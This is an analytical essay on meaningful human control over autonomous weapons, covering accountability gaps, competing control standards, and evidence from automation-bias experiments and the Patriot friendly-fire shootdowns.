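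Heller attacks Sparrow's first premise. A reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier may honestly mistake a car for a tank. Nobody has committed a crime in either case, so Heller thinks autonomous weapons pose a problem only if they widen the existing gap in responsibility. Bo (2025) answers that states shouldn't treat that gap as inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an optimistic estimate, and the commander thinks the intelligence was good. With autonomous weapons, they can also blame a programmer, a company and a reviewer. Heller is right that Sparrow's premise would condemn much of ordinary warfare, but that doesn't justify making responsibility easier to avoid.

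McDougall considers accountability the wrong test for deciding whether to ban or restrict these weapons, because states could close the gap by amending criminal law, for example by making careless programming a war crime. But Sparrow asks whether punishment would be fair. Under a new statute, the programmer could go to prison for the tractor incident, but it would be no easier to foresee that a commander would ignore the lawyer's restriction.

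### Compensation without blame

Crootof accepts that nobody should face criminal charges if no one acted intentionally or recklessly, but she does not conclude that armies must give up the weapons. She proposes a category of "war torts", a tort being a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. These would be serious violations of humanitarian law for which the state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. Her model is the Industrial Revolution, when courts had to deal with machines that unintentionally injured strangers. She also argues for strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove fault.

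War torts would suit the tractor case well, because the families would not have to work out whether the programmer or the commander was more to blame. A state that expected to pay would also have a reason to demand better tests from its suppliers. But war torts cover only violations of the law. If the commander had taken every feasible precaution and the munition had still hit the tractor, there might be no violation and so no payment. Michael Reisman, whom Crootof cites, earlier proposed that states compensate civilians for unintended injuries even when the attack was lawful.

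A weakness of the proposal is that a rich state might decide it can afford the compensation for nine farm workers and change nothing. Crootof's own account of tort law points to this problem when she quotes the lawyer John Coffee, who wrote that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Compensation therefore works better alongside criminal liability for reckless commanders than as a replacement for it.

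### Control by the person who deploys

Another answer is to prevent the gap by deciding in advance who must be in control. *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (Chengeta, 2017) takes the view that control must lie with the person who deploys the weapon. The tracing condition is looser, because it allows the person who understands the weapon to be a designer. Under Chengeta's view, the families would not have to search four years of company records for someone to hold responsible, because the person who deployed the weapon would have been in control.

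But Crootof shows that someone can be in control of a weapon without being guilty of a crime when it does harm. A well-trained operator with good information might use a thoroughly tested weapon, and it might still do something terrible. The operator would have committed no crime, even though everyone knew who had been in control. A decision at deployment therefore can't close the gap in responsibility completely. It makes it more likely that someone knew enough to be blamed fairly, provided that this person could find out how the weapon fails and what was in the area.

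### The moral crumple zone

If those conditions are missing, a person at deployment may mainly serve to take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish studied aviation, where automated systems gradually took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Crootof retells one of her cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The aircraft had stalled, and the stall alarm fell silent when the stall went beyond the range the alarm was built for. Whenever the pilot took the right steps to recover, the alarm sounded again, which suggested that he was doing the wrong thing. The designers of the alarm had made the pilot's error much more likely. Kwik, the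 legal researcher who studied how to count attacks, uses the term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier faults in a system made inevitable.

A similar case occurred in 2018, when an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American safety investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, who had allegedly been streaming television. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. The driver may well have deserved blame, but the outcome shows how easily the person nearest an accident can be the only one charged, even when a company made many of the earlier decisions.

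The operator with the grey picture is in a worse position than that driver. An investigator could still ask why nobody pressed the button, even though four seconds may be too little time to recognise a tractor. Bo (2025) expects criminal law to pay more attention to failures to supervise as machines take over more of the work. If states made such failures easier to punish without giving operators better pictures and more time, operators would take more of the blame for harm they had little chance to prevent.

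Accountability is therefore a good reason to require an informed decision at activation, when the commander still has time to ask questions and the authority to refuse. It is a much weaker reason to require human approval of every target, unless the person approving can judge what is on the screen. Otherwise, it would be unfair to blame that person, even if their name on the approval form would satisfy an investigator.

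Fairness also supports stronger duties on designers. The commander deserves blame for the tractor only because the company had tested the software on tractors and published the result. States could require companies to disclose where their software fails and what data it was trained on, and punish people who conceal test results. They could also require weapons to keep records. Philip Alston, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings whom the Dutch advisers cite, observed that existing unmanned weapons did not store the information needed to investigate unlawful acts. If the munition kept no copy of the grey picture, the operator could not prove that the tractor had looked like a tank.

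## What a human decision at deployment must include

When the loitering munition killed nine farm workers, its army could truthfully have said that people were in control, because a commander had ordered the launch and an operator had an abort button. Whether that is enough depends on what a human decision at deployment must include. Proposals differ widely, but most resemble one of four standards.

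| Standard | What the person must know | What the person decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed activation | What the weapon looks for, how it goes wrong, and who is in the area | Whether, where and when to launch | Conditions change after launch |
| Activation within tight limits | The same, for a small area and a short time | Whether to launch under caps on target type, area and duration | The weapon can still make mistakes inside the limits, and long searches become impossible |
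| Supervision | The same, plus what the weapon is about to attack | Whether to stop it | The supervisor may lack time, attention or a radio link |
| Approval of each engagement | Enough about each target to judge it | Whether to attack that target | Some attacks are too fast, jamming blocks approval, and people may approve without thinking |

A weapon that needs approval for each engagement is no longer an autonomous weapon system. Under the other standards it still is.

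### An informed decision to activate

In 2015 the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs defended the least demanding standard. It thought people could exercise meaningful control within the "wider loop" of planning an operation, as long as the commander made a careful decision to deploy and activate the weapon.

A commander deciding whether to deploy an autonomous weapon must know how likely it is to misread its sensors, whether its settings could allow it to attack false targets, and whether there are civilians in the area. The advisers thought this required more detailed knowledge than using other weapons does, though other people may gather it. The commander should be able to foresee what might happen but need not predict the exact outcome.

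ICRAC had asked for much more, wanting commanders to have full awareness of the target area, to be able to react to any changes since they planned the attack, and to have a quick way of calling it off. The Dutch advisers replied that people have used weapons without perfect, up-to-date awareness since the invention of the catapult. That is a fair reply about perfect awareness, but the munition is in the air for two hours, which leaves far more time for the situation to change than the few seconds a catapult stone is in flight.

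*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) turns the general idea into something closer to a procedure. Kwik reviewed what states, organisations and scholars said about human control between 2013 and 2021 and found five recurring elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. He argues that each element depends on the ones before it, but that most earlier lists treated such elements as separate demands.

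Before launching the munition, the commander would learn that its software confuses tractors with tanks and that the harvest is under way. This awareness informs two choices. Weaponeering means picking a suitable weapon and settings, and context control means picking or changing the conditions of use, for example by waiting until the tractors have left. The commander can predict what the munition is likely to do only after these steps, and it is fair to hold someone responsible for a result they could predict. A commander who can't make this prediction should change the weapon or the conditions, or not launch.

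Kwik also lists three ways awareness fails: the person doesn't understand the system, trusts it too much, or knows too little about its surroundings. The commander at the town understood the system, because the manual gave the error rate, but either ignored the tractors or didn't know about them.

A commander who passes Kwik's test can still be wrong an hour later, which is the main objection in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They accept that the wider loop may work for "deliberate targeting", where planners know that a target exists and can map it, but argue that it helps little with targets that turn up during an operation, which are the ones searching weapons are meant to find. It also leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, when the state still has a duty to take care of civilians but none of its people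 can influence what happens to them. A newer version of Harpy, for example, can search for up to nine hours, during which an enemy may move a radar next to a school.

Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a definition of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur without that order. Suppose the outcome is that the munition destroys a tank and no civilian dies. In empty desert, a launch order probably gives the commander control of this outcome. Around the town, the relevantly similar situations include some in which a bus pulls up beside the tank, where the same order would kill the passengers. Himmelreich allows that a commander may control only the probability of an outcome, but the commander at the town may not know that probability.

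The Dutch advisers also wrote that a narrow task, a simple environment, a short duration and limited mobility all make a weapon's effects more predictable, so calling the advisers "unrestrained" is a little unfair. But they treated these conditions as ways to reduce risk and set no limits that a commander would have to observe.

### How the Dutch position changed

In 2021 the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which had seen no need for new legislation in 2015, called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and for rules on partially autonomous ones. It dropped the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" as unhelpful and adopted a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, as revised by Amoroso and Tamburrini. The scale runs from a person choosing every target to a weapon that follows goals set at activation with no further human involvement. The council considered weapons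 at that last level unlawful.

Much of the wider loop still survived. Harpy seems to fit the council's description of the last level exactly, and in 2015 it was the council's main example of a weapon that nobody can stop. Because Harpy can't change the criteria people gave it, the 2021 advice lists it among partially autonomous weapons, which can be lawful. So the ban may apply mainly to weapons that change their own criteria. The council also wrote that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control, which is close to its 2015 position.

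The larger change was to the requirements accompanying activation. The council proposed judging each use by the type of target, the duration, the area and the presence of civilians. Operators should be able to monitor the weapon remotely and intervene, especially when it uses potentially lethal force. The weapon should switch itself off if it operates longer or over a larger area than planned.

The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), accepted the recommendation of a ban in full. They insisted that it must not cover Goalkeeper or Patriot, and warned that too narrow a definition would leave the ban with no practical effect. They called the council's criteria a good basis for regulation but declined to endorse any definition of meaningful human control, because a missile over the open sea requires a different degree of control from chaotic fighting in a crowded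 area. That is sensible, but a commander still can't tell from it whether a two-hour search around a town is allowed.

### Activation within tight limits

A report for SIPRI and the ICRC gives the fullest account of what the limits might be. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three kinds of control:

- **Control over the weapon's settings.** People restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the size of the weapon's effects, and add a way to deactivate it. They can also mark schools and hospitals as places it may not strike.
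- **Control over the environment.** People use the weapon where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- **Control through human–machine interaction.** People supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

Together these should give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in a specific attack. According to the report, human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. The report sets no numerical limits on area or duration, and says the right combination is likely to vary.

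A rough calculation shows why area and time matter so much. Suppose the countryside around the town contains two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and three more drive in every hour across each kilometre of the search square's edge. (These numbers are invented.) If the square has sides of L kilometres and the search lasts t hours, the number of civilian vehicles that are inside at some point is

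2L² + 12Lt

The first term counts the vehicles already there at launch, and the second counts those that arrive later. The total is 200 + 240 = 440 for the 10 km square over two hours, and 8 + 4 = 12 for a 2 km square over ten minutes. If the munition inspected every vehicle and had a one in fifty chance of mistaking each for a tank, it would almost certainly make at least one mistake in the large square and would have about a 22 per cent chance of doing so in the small one.

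That is still high, so tight limits don't make up for poor software. But they also change what the commander can check. Someone with a small drone could look at eight vehicles before launch and postpone the attack if any resembled a tank, but couldn't do that for 200 vehicles, let alone for the 240 that haven't arrived yet.

Limiting a weapon to a ten-minute search of a small square makes it useful only to an army that already knows roughly where the tank is. The British Brimstone missile has a mode that works much like this. An operator designates a "kill box", and the missile looks for vehicles inside it. Brimstone can't loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that there are targets in the box, or the missile will be wasted. Even so, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, the early version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal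 Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. One campaign's rules don't settle what the law requires everywhere, but in this case the force using the weapon wanted more human control than setting a box and a time limit.

### The case against oversight during the attack

The philosopher Wood thinks limits set in advance can be enough. In his 2026 paper on autonomous systems and human will, he argues against requiring anyone to watch or approve an attack as it happens.

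Wood reasons that control is a relation between what a person intends and what the weapon does. People can secure that relation before an attack by choosing the hardware, place, time and targeting parameters. Each choice rules out some of the things the weapon could otherwise do, until what remains closely matches the user's intention. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading". He adds that if people had to exercise control during the attack, then planting anti-tank mines, launching fire-and-forget missiles and firing long-range artillery would all be inherently wrong, which he thinks they clearly are not.

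He also objects that a demand for direct control over each attack is a disguised ban. It would rule out the systems that protect ships and vehicles from missiles, which many critics of autonomous weapons accept. It might even rule out an ordinary rocket that splits into several warheads, since whoever fires it can't foresee the conditions when it splits.

This is a convincing objection to a single rule for all weapons, but a less convincing defence of any particular search. Wood himself says precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the distance and time between launch and impact increase. He also assumes that users act in good faith.

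One of his examples, however, is someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. He says this person has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. That sense of control is enough for assigning blame. But people who ask for meaningful control over a weapon usually want control over who gets hit, which this shooter doesn't have.

### Supervision with the power to stop

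A supervisor needs everything the commander knew at launch, along with a current picture of what the weapon is about to attack. The ICRC's conditions for supervision also include enough time to intervene and a working communications link. The supervisor decides only whether to interrupt, so the attack goes ahead if the supervisor is absent or distracted. If the rule required approval instead, the same inattention would prevent the attack.

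Supervision also takes more people than an army may expect. Boulanin and colleagues report a rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

One staffing rule calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload (what the vehicle carries), and one safety officer. If each loitering munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, a single munition needs three people and a group of ten needs 21. One person can't watch the targets, the surroundings and the state of the machine at once, but too many people are hard to coordinate. An army that buys munitions in large numbers to save on staff is unlikely to follow this rule.

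A requirement for human supervision must also specify what the weapon does when an enemy jams the link to its operator. If it continues the attack, only the original launch decision protects civilians, but if it aborts, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. Boulanin and colleagues consider supervision insufficient by itself in most situations, and they want technical fail-safes and additional people who can act as checks.

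Amoroso and Tamburrini add that faster weapons could leave supervisors with only an illusion of control, and that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override a choice the machine has already made.

### Approval of each engagement

Requiring a person to approve every target is a useful safeguard only if that person knows enough to judge the strike. Roff and Moyes (2016) warn, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, about people who press "fire" on a computer's cue. To approve a strike on a vehicle properly, a person has to know what the vehicle is, why the software suggested it, what the strike would achieve and who is nearby. A commander who studied one road for an hour before a weapon searched it for five minutes may have exercised more control than an operator who approves forty grey pictures in an afternoon.

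Even a conscientious person at the trigger usually depends on others. Merel Ekelhof argues in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context. When the pilot she describes bombs a compound on a cloudy night, he approves the engagement by releasing the bomb, but other people chose the target. A rule requiring only that a person release the weapon would permit attacks that nobody had checked recently, but requiring that person to verify the target personally would forbid much of ordinary bombing.

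A better rule would let several people share the knowledge but require it to reach someone who can still stop the attack. In Minab, the analyst who noted changes at the site had part of the necessary knowledge, but it never reached the people choosing targets. The rule would also apply to the farm workers' case, where somebody in the army presumably knew about the harvest.

### Matching the standard to the weapon

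Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single standard of human control suits every weapon. They identify three purposes for human control: a person should be able to prevent an unlawful attack when the machine goes wrong, somebody should be answerable for the result, and a moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives. The degree of control should be enough to achieve all three for the particular weapon and the place where it is used.

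The five levels of the scale are legible as a list of who does what:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

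Level 3 is approval of each engagement, level 4 is supervision, and both forms of activation are at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 for every weapon by default. This is stricter than any of the four standards, because approving the software's choice would not be enough. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level.

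They would allow level 3 for targets that people had already picked during planning, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed. They would also allow it for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, though somebody would still have to check whether a crew had surrendered. They would accept level 4 for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming shells. A slightly more permissive earlier version of the model, in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, allowed level 4 for the defence of any site or vehicle with people in it, without limiting the weapon's targets to objects. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts in favour of stricter control.

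They call level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, except that limits on area and time could be enough if they were so strict that people could reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator. Their example is a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but the person who fired them chose that line.

This qualification brings Amoroso and Tamburrini closer to Wood. Both sides accept that a person can sometimes settle everything important before launch. In doubtful cases, Wood would leave the judgement to a competent commander, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the use until states had agreed to it. Forbidding doubtful uses protects civilians better if commanders tend to overestimate what they know, but it would also block some harmless uses for years, because states rarely agree quickly about weapons.

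### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of human control with command. They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail, and that the human role should move to command as machines become more capable.

In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability for an operation, while control covers only directing how others carry it out. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which the commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The commander also assigns roles, sets rules and tracks progress. Hepworth and colleagues would extend a version of this to machines, though they answer "Yes and No" on whether a machine can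 meet several of its principles.

The example of the tank at the bridge shows the attraction. A commander who tells a platoon to get the infantry across the river by noon doesn't have to tell it to stop attacking tanks for that purpose once the enemy has abandoned the bridge. The loitering munition, ordered to look for armoured vehicles in a square, keeps looking for them. A machine that understood the purpose could respond to the change.

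In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that no existing or foreseeable weapon genuinely understood higher-level goals. Large language models make that judgement less certain, since they can work from a purpose stated in ordinary words. But mission command also depends on trust between people who have trained together. A subordinate can ask what the commander meant, and can be punished for ignoring it. A machine with more freedom to interpret its orders is also harder to predict, which makes Kwik's test harder to pass. Explaining the purpose well makes no difference to the munition as it exists, because its software cannot use that explanation.

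### A ship's missile defence and a radar-seeking munition

The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns have to react too fast for a crew to approve each shot, so shot-by-shot approval can't be a universal rule. Informed activation is much more useful for these guns. Before switching the gun to automatic, the crew can find out whether friendly aircraft or airliners are nearby and can warn others to stay away. Supervision also helps, even if nobody can react to a single shot, because the system may stay on for hours. Somebody watching the radar can turn it off when a helicopter approaches or after it has fired at the wrong thing.

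Harpy is a harder case because it detects radars but not the people next to them. Its target profile is narrow, since few civilian objects emit the signals of a military radar. An informed decision to launch it may be enough human control when the target is a radar on an uninhabited island. For mobile radars on land, the commander would need to know where the radars might be over the next nine hours.

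Cutting the search to ten minutes would solve most of that problem but remove much of the weapon's value. An enemy can switch off its radar when it expects an attack but can't keep it off indefinitely, which is why a munition that can wait overhead for hours is useful. With a camera and a radio link, the army could keep the long search and still have somebody look at the site before the strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require at least that. Harpy might be acceptable under the 2021 Dutch advice without this check if the area, duration and surroundings were suitable.

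### The munition near the town

The two-hour search around the town fails the test for informed activation because no commander can predict who will be in an area of 100 square kilometres during that time. Searching a smaller area for less time helps, but this software still poses a considerable risk to a handful of tractors unless someone has looked at them first.

Supervision failed in the farm workers' case because the operator had only four seconds to look at a poor picture. The munition could carry a better camera and wait another minute before it dives. There would then be little reason to prefer supervision to approval, since an operator with a minute to look also has time to approve the strike.

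Jamming is the more serious obstacle. If the link fails, the munition could go on searching a smaller area that somebody checked just before launch, and otherwise fly away or ditch. The army would miss some chances to attack tanks, but it should probably accept that around a town.

### The landmine

Once someone has decided to lay a mine, it explodes without any further human decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that landmines arguably fit the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and Wood uses anti-tank mines to show that control needn't continue until the attack.

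A mine has a crude target profile, often little more than a minimum weight. It covers almost no ground, so L in the search-square calculation is close to zero, and the person who lays the mine knows exactly where it will explode. But t may be many years, and in that time either a tank or a farmer's lorry may cross the spot. A decision to lay the mine that was well informed at the time may be worthless a decade later, when the war is over and nobody remembers where the mines are.

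Armies can reduce the danger with fences, warning signs and maps, or with mines that deactivate themselves. Boulanin and colleagues cite anti-vehicle mines and sea mines as weapons that already depend on control over the environment. So the anti-tank mine supports Wood's argument only when someone controls its surroundings or limits how long it stays active. An unmarked mine that lasts for decades is an example of an attack that no one controls any more.

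The munition is also harder to avoid than a minefield. A driver who sees a fence and a warning sign can stay out of a minefield, but the munition comes to the people in its square, who don't know that the square exists.

### Drones that finish the attack

Some drones used in Ukraine more closely resemble guided missiles. An operator flies the drone using its camera and marks a vehicle. Software then follows that vehicle and completes the attack, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. By Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasoning about missiles that lock onto a chosen target, this is level 1 because a person has selected the target and started the attack.

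The operator may also know more than Ekelhof's pilot does, having just watched the target move. Little is likely to change if the remaining flight takes only seconds, but a crew that surrenders in that time may die because the drone, like a shell, cannot be called back.

The drone stops fitting this description if it loses the vehicle and picks another. This is a realistic worry, because a Bumblebee drone lost its target at Fort Benning. If the software searches for the same object again, it may only be finishing the operator's attack, but if it accepts any similar object, the drone has become an autonomous weapon system. The operator may have no link to the drone by then and has set no limits on area or time.

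Changing what a drone does after it loses its target may take only a few lines of code, and an operator might not know which version of the software is on the drone. Companies in Ukraine update their recognition software often, and an update could change this behavior without changing anything on the operator's screen.

The American directive's rule for drones that lose their radio link would also work for a drone that loses track of the vehicle its operator marked. If it can't find the vehicle again, it should break off or crash somewhere harmless. An operator may have marked a white van after watching soldiers load ammunition into it, but that is not yet a reason to attack the van parked behind it.

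## Evidence on whether operators exercise the control they are given

Supervision and approval of each engagement, the two standards that put a person closest to the strike, work only if that person is able and willing to disagree with the machine. An operator who marks a white van after watching soldiers load it with ammunition has clearly made a decision, but one who presses "approve" because software has drawn a red box around the van may not have. Researchers have run experiments on whether people can and will challenge a machine's output, and inquiries into several accidents describe what operators knew and did in war.

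### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants could then change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

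In two experiments, a robot gave random answers that disagreed with participants' identifications half the time. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They still changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67.3 per cent in the online experiment, which had 423. When the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

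Accuracy can fall below chance when people give way to a random adviser who disagrees with them. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time, the adviser is right in only 35 per cent of the cases where they disagree, so giving way is usually a mistake. These participants couldn't discover that, because nobody told them which answers had been correct.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a humanoid robot that gestured and talked in 67.9 per cent of cases, and to a plain machine that displayed its answer as text in 65.1 per cent. An army therefore can't expect to solve the problem by making its software look less human.

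The participants were students and members of the public, so none of this shows how trained soldiers behave. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task, essentially a memory test, doesn't model real targeting. The participants did resist in some useful ways. They were less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and those who kept their initial answers had been more confident in them.

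### Cadets and civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which people could check the advice they received. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

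Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of those cases. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore increase reliance on it, and greater familiarity may reduce it. But these rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not measure how often the advice misled people.

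In May 2025, the same researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

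Those percentages understate the problem because the AI was right in many of the trials. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds with a four in nine chance of AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with advice, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, and to treat cadets who kept that answer as having rejected the advice.

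The cadets' advantage is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had done better during practice, with 77 per cent of answers correct against 52 per cent, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

Even the civilians in this experiment resisted wrong advice far more often than Holbrook's participants resisted the robot. The rates aren't directly comparable, partly because wrong advice sometimes matched a participant's own wrong answer, but the most plausible explanation for the difference is that the wings and tail stayed on the screen, while the symbol that gave the answer in Holbrook's experiment had disappeared. The operator who saw the tractor as a small grey picture was in a situation more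 like that of Holbrook's participants.

In both experiments, people had to answer before they received advice. An operator whose targeting screen marks a vehicle as a tank sees that label first and may never form an independent opinion, so the experiments may underestimate the problem in this respect.

People can be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, although people might not notice or admit doing so. An operator who distrusts a computer's morals may still accept its classification of a grey shape as a tank. Holbrook's online participants rated the robot's ability at their task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

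### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their system sent an electronic request for identification, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the pilots. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

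Many of the causes came before that minute. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. No one had loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their exercises had not focused on false alarms.

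The crew could have refused to fire, but little on their screen suggested that they should. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. To see a reason to wait, the crew would have needed to know how often the system raised false alarms, or that friendly aircraft were returning along that route.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed procedure and not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. If the crew did follow procedure, automation bias is only part of the explanation, because they did roughly what their army had taught them to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures call for more trust in software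 than its accuracy justifies, the error originates with senior commanders rather than the operator's psychology.

Eleven days after the Tornado, on 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the invasion, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An American general asked for a separate study of human performance. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the study's main conclusion was that crews had suffered a "loss of effective control". Crews had effective control only if they, not the automated system, made the final decision to shoot.

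### From operator to supervisor

The Patriot crews' situation was part of a longer trend. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued automated functions in 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems involved in shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapons to supervising them, a role that was "minimal but impossibly complex".

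In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, operators make all the critical firing decisions. In automatic mode, the system can fire without further action from them once they have set it to "ready". Their remaining job is to notice the rare occasions when the computer is wrong. It is hard to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and when an unusual situation arises, operators have to understand it within seconds. Operators who no longer identify aircraft themselves also lose the practice they need to catch the computer's mistakes.

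The army made this worse by reducing training and experience among Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, because it had so much confidence in the automatic mode. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Since 1987, American law had required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences used lethal force. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, thought that in practice a "warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy the requirement.

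Another of the accidents shows that factors other than automation matter. In January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, expected American cruise missiles, and couldn't reach their superiors. It is uncertain whether the system was in automatic or manual mode, but Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual. If so, the accident is better evidence about fear, haste and isolation than about automation.

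Their study also can't show how often supervision works, because it starts from disasters, and nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly overrules the computer. The cases show how control can fail, and the list of 28 systems shows that similar arrangements are common, but neither gives a failure rate.

Operators can also trust a system too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*. They write that its crew rejected a correct identification of the Iranian airliner that the ship shot down in 1988. The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, found that the ship's system couldn't determine aircraft types and that people had to make that judgement, so on that account the crew had no correct identification to reject.

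### Review times in AI-assisted targeting

Armies now also use AI decision-support systems to suggest targets on land, and people then decide whether to attack. These systems are not autonomous weapons, but they raise the same question of whether a person who approves what software proposes is exercising control, and that person often has far more targets to review.

In Gaza, Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to produce target recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. According to early press reports, people had only seconds to review each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and cite a 2024 *Washington Post* article. In their view, the number of errors depended on how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. They make these claims in a footnote and give no measured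 review times, so this doesn't settle the dispute. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the most important human decision before any individual review, when they chose how much doubt to accept.

More is known about speed in the American campaign against Iran in 2026, but for a different part of the process. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, 20 people in one army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

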